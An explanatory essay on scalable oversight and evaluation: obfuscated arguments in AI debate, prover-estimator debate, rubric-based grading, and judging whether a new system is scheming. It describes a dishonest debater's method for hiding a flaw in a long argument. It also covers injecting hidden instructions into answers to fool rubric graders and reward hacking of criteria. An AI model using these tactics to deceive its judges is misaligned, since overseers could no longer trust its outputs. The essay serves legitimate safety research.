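In formal logic the recipe works exactly. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and A ⇒ F ("A implies F"). One of them is false. The debater then picks two more such statements, B and C. To support A, the debater asserts

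B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.

To support A ⇒ F, the debater asserts

C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

Whichever of A, B and C are true, exactly one of these four statements is false, and each is equally likely to be false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, and still only one is false.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors apart from itself. The honest debater runs a test that can show a number has such factors without finding them, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which one without being able to factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can therefore only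 say that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted because he had unlimited computing power in the theory. Without it, he might not know where the error is, like the honest debater here. Barnes and Christiano did not expect debate to fail on RSA-2048 itself, since the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that proving the test correct is much easier than factoring. They found it harder to show such a difference in difficulty in physics.

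Checking steps at random doesn't help much. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps, one of them is flawed, and the judge checks 10. The judge has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 500 steps for a 50% chance. If 100 of the steps were flawed, the same 10 checks would find at least one of them about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument that is short enough to check almost completely, or one that fails only if many of its steps fail.

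The judge could refuse to accept any long argument that depends on every step, but honest arguments often depend on every step too. For two of the physics problems, less than half of the honest argument took around 30 statements. To side with the honest debater on the final statements, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If a conclusion needs 30 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be true, the conclusion is 74% likely. If each step is 96% likely, the conclusion is 29% likely. The two cases differ by three percentage points per step, and people rating single steps about a film review disagreed by far more than that.

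As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. But when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said the team had not tested this systematically, so the evidence comes mostly from one group's experience with one kind of question. The reader also suggested a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may just feel that one approach will get messy.

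### Why amplification has the same problem

Barnes and Christiano thought that obfuscated arguments might also limit iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question and copies of a model answer the pieces. Barnes explained that the equivalent there is a split that includes questions the model can't answer correctly. The resulting tree of questions then produces a wrong answer, and a person can't always distinguish it from a good tree without examining all of it.

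Factored evaluation is vulnerable for the same reason. Its trees stay manageable if the rival expert can choose which step to contest, as in Ought's Most Interesting Branch. But this requires the rival to know where the flaw is. Judges could instead rate every step, as they did in the Ebert experiment, but this is practical only for small trees.

These problems are difficult to evaluate because experts often know an answer for different reasons than the ones they would have to explain. A physicist may be justified in being 90% sure of an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over years. Writing out an argument for it in steps that a layperson can check may take far too long, and those instincts may not help the physicist find a mistake in someone else's version of the argument.

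### What the theory promises, and to whom

Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Under the same assumption, cross-examination extends the result to NEXP, a class that includes problems where the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially longer than the question. In principle, the judge could then settle a question whose argument is far too long for anyone to read, as long as a person could understand each step.

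Real debaters also have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the much smaller class MA. In these problems, one side can write down a complete proof of manageable length, and the judge can check it with the help of random choices. Debate then adds little, because both sides could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

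In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accepted this restriction and reduced the human's work. One AI system writes the complete argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges that step. The honest system needs only polynomially many computation steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

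Factored evaluation still requires somebody to write out every step. Suppose an AI system's argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000 simpler steps. Writing out the full argument would then take about a million steps. If the system justified only the one step that its opponent disputed, it would need to write about 2,000. But this works only if the opponent disputes the right step, and obfuscated arguments prevent the opponent from finding it.

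*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explored a way to expose a debater who falsely claims to be able to answer certain questions. In the factoring example, the honest side multiplies two primes it chose and asks a fresh copy of the opponent about the factors of the product. The honest side already knows the factors, so it can tell if the opponent answers wrongly. This works only if the honest side can invent a convincing problem together with its solution. The post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, where doing this is too hard.

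### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, took a different approach, in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. Guan and Hou tried a version of it on QuALITY. With Alice as the prover and Bob, the critic, as the estimator, the full rules including the rewards are:

1. Alice answers the root question with yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
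2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and an agreed rule recombines them into a verdict on the larger claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
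5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The possible rewards grow each round. Bob may lie for a while, but eventually he has to contradict himself or face human judgement, and an honest Alice can then win back more than she has lost.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can defeat the argument without finding the false subclaim by saying that each has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. His estimates still imply that the root claim is false, and Alice cannot pick out the subclaim where 90% is badly wrong. If she picks a subclaim and splits it in the same way, Bob's probabilities for the new subclaims are typically off by only one percentage point.

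#### The stability condition

However, Bob can say the same thing about a true claim. If Alice needs ten subclaims and all of them are true, Bob can still say that each has a 90% chance of being true and that one is false. Each probability is off by only ten points, but together they lead to the wrong verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

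P(the verdict on the whole changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of the studies do. Overturning the majority requires at least a quarter of the supporting studies, or one sixth of all studies, to be wrong, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of changing, even if the errors tend to occur together. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, and a proof that needs all 1,000 of its steps has ρ = 1,000.

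The main theorem has two parts, where d is the number of levels in the tree:

- If Alice can split a question stably and knows the answers to her own subclaims, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most s/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. Here s is the share of questions that she answers correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few subclaims.

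So if Alice answers only 70% of questions correctly, she earns at most about 70% of what she is guaranteed for complete honesty. The second part doesn't depend on stability. If the only available argument for a true conclusion is unstable, the method will reject that conclusion, but Alice still won't gain on average by arguing for a false one. Ought made a similar choice when it preferred precision to recall.

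The proof does not by itself give a working method. It covers the average over many questions, not each individual verdict. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is already about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on questions that are too hard to check. Guan and Hou's failure to train a useful estimator is consistent with this gap, though their models were small. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the earlier preprint, whose definition of stability did not support the result.

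In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about how serious obfuscated arguments are. She thought the difficulty had always been distinguishing honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a method that rejects both does not solve that problem. She did not think the method could handle the original examples. She also conceded that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. It is therefore still unknown how often people's natural arguments are stable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among the questions they want answered.

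### The price of needing every step

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the verdict, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the subclaim that remains at the end. Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false.

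Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim, when in fact most do not. As in the drug example, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, she may have misdescribed only one, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

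For a tree with d levels, each debate has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false root claim. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, even if every claim rested on 99 papers or subclaims and the full tree had about 9.5 billion endpoints. Debate loses this advantage when the argument needs every step. If each claim needs all ten of its subclaims, three levels give 1,000 final steps, and the guaranteed chance per debate is 1 in 1,000, the same as checking one final step at random.

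Li and colleagues also improved the guarantee so that it holds for each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But they proved that no method can do substantially better if it can only ask for human verdicts and has no other information about human judgement. They thought it implausible that anyone could read the workings of human judgement like a computer program, but had more hope of using Bob's own ability to solve the problems. A mathematician reviewing a proof, for example, first checks the places where such proofs tend to fail, rather than picking lines at random.

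### Checking proofs step by step

Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, which is partly why they chose physics problems that needed looser reasoning. A proof written in a formal language such as Lean doesn't need sampling or debate, because a program checks every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

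Most proofs are in ordinary language, and people can miss errors in them. Barnes and Christiano noted that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. Language models now do some of the checking. Li and colleagues point to DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning that was trained using one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism. This resembles factored evaluation, in which a fresh judge examines an objection before anyone relies on it. The extra check is useful because a critic can invent errors as well as miss them.

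Developers use such critics in large-scale training, which suggests that their criticism is informative on average, but doesn't show that they reliably find a single flaw in a long proof. A critic that catches only common mistakes could still improve a model's training. A debate also needs a judge who can follow the objection, as the wrong verdicts on Kenton and colleagues' logic puzzles showed.

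## Open-ended answers graded by a list of criteria

Unlike a physics problem, a request for a short story, a project plan or an explanation of an illness has better and worse answers but no single right one. Researchers often grade such answers with a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score.

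Like the fact-checking programs, a rubric usually splits the judging only once. Nobody splits a criterion that is hard to judge any further, no rival experts argue about it, and the judge normally reads the whole answer. The evidence is therefore mostly about whether many small verdicts can add up to a sound judgement of quality. The rubric's author decides what counts as good, which can't be looked up in an encyclopaedia the way a date can.

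### Two answers that change places

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of that criterion.

One rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The standard calculation gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the 780 units correctly and recommends giving all of them in four hours. Answer B recommends 150 units and explains why, but shows no calculation.

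| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains what one of the blood values indicates | 2 | Yes | No |
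| Points out of 22 | | 13 | 9 |

Answer A wins 59% to 41%, although its advice is dangerous by the rubric's own standard. If the weight for the recommended dose rises from 5 to 10, Answer B wins 14 points to 13. (The original rubric also has a one-point penalty, which would not change either result.) The yes-or-no verdicts are the same under both weightings, so a judge can get every criterion right and still approve the worse answer.

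### Medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers in 5,000 conversations about health. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. A language model applies the criteria, so the scores are useful only if the model's verdicts match physicians'.

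*JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, compares grading by language models with grading by physicians on 52 of the original cases. The models reached a balanced F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians' verdicts, while the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728. The models therefore matched the physicians' verdicts somewhat less well than another physician would have, but the physicians also disagreed often. Those disagreements do not necessarily cancel out in the total score. When two physicians graded 78 cases for the Japanese version, their scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where full marks are 1.

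Other medical rubrics show closer agreement. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), an automated judge reached F1 scores of 0.844 and 0.808 against two groups of physicians, each of which made 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers. In *MedRealMM* (2026), three language models gave average scores within 3% of each other. GPT-5 agreed with physicians less on criteria that award points than on criteria that deduct them (0.768 versus 0.920 on a measure that corrects for chance), apparently because the physicians awarded points more readily.

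But a model that agrees with physicians on one medical task may not do so on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared language models with physicians on five tasks, and no unmodified model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed only 28% to 30% of the time. Claude was the harshest of the three on one task and the most lenient on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five models reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking each criterion separately. A model that can tell whether an answer is complete may still be poor at judging whether the treatment is appropriate.

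### Criteria as training rewards

A rubric can also supply the reward for training a model. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and training made the small model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones. Another language model had written the criteria for each question, usually with the help of a reference answer.

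The study compared three main ways for the judge to score an answer: give one score from 1 to 10 without criteria, decide on each criterion separately and add up the weights of those met, or read all the criteria and then give one overall score. The last method did best overall. Compared with scoring without criteria, it improved the trained model's results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA, a difficult science test. These are relative gains, and the larger one needs some caution because HealthBench itself grades with rubrics. GPQA is multiple choice, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the model had learned more than how to satisfy a list of criteria.

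Another experiment helps explain why criteria are useful. The figures are scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that Gunjal and colleagues kept out of training.

| How the judge gave its overall score | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Criteria in view | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, a model used the reference answer to write the criteria, while in the top row the judge saw it directly. Criteria added about eight percentage points when there was no reference answer but only about four when there was one. They therefore seem to help partly by showing the judge what a good answer contains, which a sample answer can also do. Criteria from physicians scored 34.8%, about the same as those a model wrote from reference answers.

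These results support writing criteria down but not judging each one separately, because an overall score given using the criteria beat the weighted sum. The weights also made little difference to training. The model scored 37.2% with labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, and 38.8% without them. So weights can reverse the order of two answers, as in the acidosis example, without having much effect on average.

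### Chats with real users

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for judging each criterion separately. The study used 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, with answers from 16 language models. GPT-5.2 wrote about 13 criteria for each conversation. Three other models then judged the answers, either by giving a yes or no on each criterion or by using a checklist as guidance and giving one score from 1 to 10.

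When the three judges gave overall scores, the two that disagreed most ranked only 7 of the 16 models in the same place. When they gave separate verdicts, the pair that disagreed most agreed on 14. After Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed unhelpful criteria, all three judges agreed on all 16.

The figure of 14 is fairer because the researchers chose which criteria to remove using the same judges and the same 16 models that appear in the final ranking. For example, they dropped criteria that the two highest-scoring models failed and the lowest-scoring model passed. Removing evidence that contradicts the ranking makes the ranking look more stable. The original difference was also modest, since most disagreements with overall scores were between models close together in the ranking, and the average rank correlation was already 0.986.

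Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. If all three apply a list of criteria that rewards the wrong things, they will agree on the wrong ranking. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had not yet compared the scores with people's judgements. GPT-5.2 came first on the criteria it had written, and one of its answers had served as a reference for writing them. The experiment can't rule out that the criteria favoured its style, though it may well have been the best model.

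Gunjal and colleagues may have found different results because they measured success differently. Separate verdicts can make judges more consistent without making their scores a better guide for training. The Prosa judges also received all the criteria for an answer at once, so an overall impression could still influence each verdict. The conversations were suited to rubrics too, because the researchers had removed those without a clear request that a judge could evaluate.

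### Legal work, where comparison did better

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting arguments or advising a client on a merger. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions, which differed in qualities such as depth, precision and nuance, so that the order of quality was known. Fifty-one practising lawyers then either scored the three versions with a rubric that legal experts had written, or chose the better version overall from each pair.

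The lawyers' direct comparisons favoured the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, while their rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric. When the researchers combined all the judgements on each task, the average correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The gap looks much larger here because combining judgements removes random errors and each task has only three versions to put in order.

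Scores on separate criteria often did not distinguish the versions. In about three quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion, both versions received the same number of points. If the criterion is whether a memo mentions a contract clause, a brief mention earns as many points as a careful analysis.

Chen and colleagues take the study as evidence that legal quality is hard to split into parts, but Yang and colleagues are more cautious because the better versions also tended to be longer. They rewrote some of the weaker versions to reverse which version was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the above-chance preference for the better versions was associated with length. Without that share, the success rate for comparisons would be about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%, although longer answers may also have earned more rubric points. Preferring longer answers isn't always a bias,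 since careful legal analysis often takes more words. The rubrics may also have measured different qualities from those the researchers varied.

The two methods can be combined. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, reports that a language model that compared answers with each other while seeing the rubric graded US exams as well as one that scored each answer separately. Nobody seems to have tested comparisons in which the judge also gives a reason for each criterion.

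### Stories and style

The quality of a story may depend on how its parts fit together. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that rubrics fail for this reason. For example, a character's psychology affects which events make sense, so a judge can't score the character and the plot independently. The project had tried an elaborate scheme that divided creative quality into a tree of smaller dimensions, but abandoned it as a failure.

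Creative quality may still be more than personal taste. *LitBench* (2025) cites psychological research in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poems and prose. It is less clear whether they could have written down what made the better pieces good.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of such shared preferences a list can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including fiction, humour, mathematics and academic papers, together with evidence of which ones people had preferred. The comparison worked as follows:

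1. Several programs proposed criteria that might predict people's preferences.
2. A language model read each text and scored it on the criteria.
3. One model learned to predict the preferences from these scores.
4. Another learned to predict them from the texts themselves, with the scores available as well.

If the model that read the texts predicted people's preferences better, those preferences depended on something the criteria missed. Spangher and colleagues measured the chance that a model ranks a preferred text above one that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 50%. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, increasing the criteria from 8 to 144 raised the figure only from 60.7% to 66.5%. They estimated that even an unlimited search for criteria would reach only about 66.8%. The model that read the stories reached 79%, or roughly 73% after the researchers corrected for clues unrelated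 to quality.

Spangher and colleagues tried several other formulas for combining the criteria, including some that let criteria affect each other, and none did better. In their data, the main problem was that the scores lacked the necessary information, so combining them differently could not recover it. This result also counts against the simplest version of the argument that rubrics fail because they treat criteria as independent.

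When the two models chose different stories as the best in a group, the readers' favourite was the text-reading model's choice about 1.5 times as often as the criteria-based model's. The models also disagreed about 22 computer-written stories for a prompt about a necromancer. The criteria-based model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. It met every criterion for rising tension and payoff but neither of the criteria for voice. The text-reading model chose a first-person account with no dialogue that began with a murdered girl called Janet. It met both criteria for voice but none for rising tension and payoff. Each model ranked the other's choice around tenth. No readers judged these two stories, so it is not known which choice was better.

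For lists of the best stories chosen by experts, the model that read the texts had no advantage over the criteria, but for stories rated by the public, the criteria captured only 57% of the preferences that the models could predict. Across all seven fields, criteria tended to capture expert selections best and popular votes worst. Surprisingly, criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes on Reddit.

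For creative writing, separate criteria in this study were worse than an overall verdict at predicting what ordinary readers like and about equally good at predicting experts' selections. But the overall verdict came from a model trained on many past choices. A person who reads a story once, or a model without that training, might do worse than the criteria. The equal performance on experts' selections shows only that the model reading the stories could not predict an editor's taste any better than the criteria could, not that the criteria fully explain that taste.

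### Criteria that overlap or leave something out

The acidosis rubric has a common fault, which is that its criteria overlap. Three of them cover the same calculation (the formula, the steps and the patient's data) and are together worth 11 of the 22 points, so an answer can earn half the points by getting that one calculation right.

The criteria also depend on each other. Calculating the full 780 units helps the patient only if the answer then recommends a safe first dose. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that a weighted sum assumes each criterion contributes independently. Chen and colleagues describe research that found that some criteria in real rubrics are prerequisites for others, and showed that ignoring this gives answers undeserved credit. A rule that an unsafe dose fails the whole answer would fix this example, but somebody has to foresee the need for it.

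Missing criteria are harder to notice because the list looks complete without them. Chen and colleagues cite a study of long research reports in which 39.4% of the criteria covered things that users expect but do not ask for. A rubric that only repeats the user's instructions would miss them. Even the best systems in the study met fewer than 68% of the criteria.

As with the answer about ambulances in Japan, a high total can hide one decisive error. *SoK* describes a Polish study of an examination for a board that hears appeals about public contracts. A language model received the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave three computer-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37.

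Rubrics may also stop being useful near the top of the scale. Two answers that meet every criterion get the same score, even if one is much better. Chen and colleagues report that this matters in training, where a model eventually has to learn the difference between good and excellent answers.

### Answers written to satisfy the list

Training a model on a rubric rewards it for satisfying the criteria by any means that works, including ones the rubric's author did not intend. The crudest is to include instructions to the grader in the answer. *SoK* reports that attacks using hidden instructions succeeded 56.9% of the time on average against graders that used rubrics.

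Ordinary training on a list of criteria could gradually remove the qualities that the list omits. Spangher and colleagues looked for this risk by having language models write a range of answers to each prompt. The answers that the text-reading model scored highest ranked at about the 70th percentile on the criteria, while those that the criteria-based model scored highest ranked at only about the 60th percentile on the text-reading model's scores. Selecting by the criteria therefore lost more of what they omit than selecting for overall quality lost of what they measure. But Spangher and colleagues didn't train a model on either kind of score, and they compared only the two models' scores, so the result doesn't show that readers would find the answers worse.

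### Who writes the list

Language models now write many rubrics, and they often choose poor criteria. Chen and colleagues describe a test with 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by about 27% on average. The models' criteria tended to cover format and length and to neglect requirements such as whether a plan was feasible. In another experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with carelessly generated criteria.

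People who write rubrics also make choices that aren't visible in the final score. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) uses a Korean essay rubric in which a panel assigned 40 points to content, 10 to organisation and 50 to expression. The panel also added two criteria for creativity. Creative content earns either 10 points or none, so that one yes-or-no judgement counts as much as the essay's entire organisation. Another panel could reasonably choose different weights and get a different winner.

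Written definitions can change how severely graders judge a mistake. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two language models without a rubric agreed only slightly more than chance on the severity of errors in AI-written clinical notes (kappa of 0.177). Both models that were given definitions and examples graded more severely than models had without them. The rubric gave the graders a standard, but their verdicts also reflected its author's view of what counts as critical.

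### Refining the criteria

The most direct improvement is to write new criteria for each request. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether an answer is concise, did worse than criteria written for the particular question. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list, there is some standard of quality that its scores don't correlate with. No fixed list can therefore suit every task, but the standards a list fails on may not be ones that people hold.

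Researchers have tried several other repairs:

- Recursive Rubric Decomposition, the method on which Prosa based its criteria, splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes those that overlap or conflict.
- DR Tulu, a system for writing research reports, adds new criteria during training, including penalties for tricks that the model has started to use.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sends criteria with a definite answer to a program that applies fixed rules, and leaves only the vague ones to a language model's judgement.
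- Another approach counts errors instead of merits, because a request with many good answers may still have a limited number of typical mistakes.

These methods can correct known faults, but a longer list of criteria won't necessarily settle what its terms mean. Spangher and colleagues mention food inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. The disagreement fell when inspectors reviewed each other's work, but not when rules were added. In Spangher and colleagues' own study, annotators could often say that a preferred text was clear or original but struggled to describe those qualities further.

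### Rubrics that split more than once

A few rubrics are structured as trees. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) built one in *PentestJudge* to grade an AI agent that tests computer networks by breaking into them. Experts divided a good test into goals, such as reaching a certain level of access, staying unnoticed and being thorough. They then divided these goals into smaller ones until each could be checked with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent had left a particular machine alone. The score for each higher branch is the weighted average of the scores for the branches below it.

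The judge is a language model that answers one of these small questions at a time, searching a record of the agent's actions for evidence. These records averaged 138 tool calls. This method is closer to factored evaluation than grading a whole answer. The best judge reached an F1 of 0.83 against human experts, and weaker models could judge the work of stronger ones.

That result covers only the small questions, because Caldwell and colleagues did not test whether the combined scores matched an expert's overall opinion. Here too, a good average could hide one serious breach, such as breaking into the forbidden machine. The experts also designed the tree in advance, whereas in factored evaluation the judge can ask new questions about whatever the experts dispute in a particular answer.

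## Research judgements on which experts disagree

A company that wants to release a new AI system may have dozens of studies of how the system behaves. Someone has to decide whether the studies together show that the system is safe. A rubric can help check that each experiment ran as described, but experts may still disagree about what the results mean.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this kind of decision. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether their successors are safe. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't "scheming", or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that this assessment could look convincing and be badly wrong even if none of the agents tried to sabotage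 it. Splitting up the judging is one possible remedy, but they doubt that existing methods are good enough. The paper contains no experiments.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has succeeded. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

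Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nearly everyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write exact rules for recognising one. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Polling more physicists would not have helped, because most shared the mistake. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

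Physicists can recover from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. A mistake in a safety assessment might come to light only after the company has released a dangerous system. Researchers also can't put the system in a position to do serious harm to see what it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from it about the new system.

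Tasks that look crisp can contain fuzzy judgements too. An AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, set up the situations and interpret what the model does. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model can tell that it is being tested. The code might run perfectly, but the result would mean little. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

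### Subquestions that still need an expert's opinion

Suppose a judge splits the safety question, and one subquestion is how relevant a certain experiment is to whether the new system is scheming. The experiment was done on a "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. The subquestion is narrower than the original question, but experts could disagree about it for similar reasons. The judge could split it again and ask whether the two models are alike in the ways that matter, but then someone has to decide which ways matter, and no quotation can settle that. If the judge gets the experiment's relevance wrong, any safety assessment that relies on it could be wrong.

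Bowkis and colleagues point out that current methods assume one person can give a clear and correct answer to each of the smallest questions. People who judged single steps about Ebert's reviews disagreed widely, even though those steps involved only a few short quotations. Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting a question is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true of alignment research.

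The parts may have to be much easier to judge than the whole question, because mistakes add up when a verdict depends on every judgement being right, as they did in Ought's trees. If someone would judge the whole question correctly 70% of the time, splitting it into ten parts with independent errors helps only if they judge each part correctly more than 96.5% of the time.

### Ten favourable studies

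Even correct answers to the subquestions can lead to a wrong verdict. In research, the answers are usually probabilities, and they often depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave and the theory is wrong, they may all be misleading.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before any studies are done. Each study has a probability of 0.8 of reporting a favourable result if the system is safe, and 0.4 if it is unsafe. All ten studies report favourable results.

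If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that the system is safe. After ten studies the odds are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, so the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption shared by all the studies is false. In that case, each study comes out favourable with probability 0.8 whether the system is safe or not. The probabilities of ten favourable results are

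P(ten favourable | safe) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

P(ten favourable | unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108.

The chance that the system is unsafe is therefore 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.107), or about 9%. This is more than 90 times the first figure, although the study results are the same.

The table adds some variations on the example. All the studies in it report favourable results.

| Evidence | Chance that the system is unsafe |
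|---|---|
| Ten studies, treated as independent | 0.1% |
| Ten studies, with the 10% doubt applied to each one separately | 0.25% |
| Ten studies that share the 10% doubt | 9.2% |
| Twenty studies that share the 10% doubt | 9.1% |
| Ten studies that share the doubt, and one that doesn't need the assumption | 4.8% |
| Ten studies, after other research has reduced the shared doubt to 1% | 1.1% |

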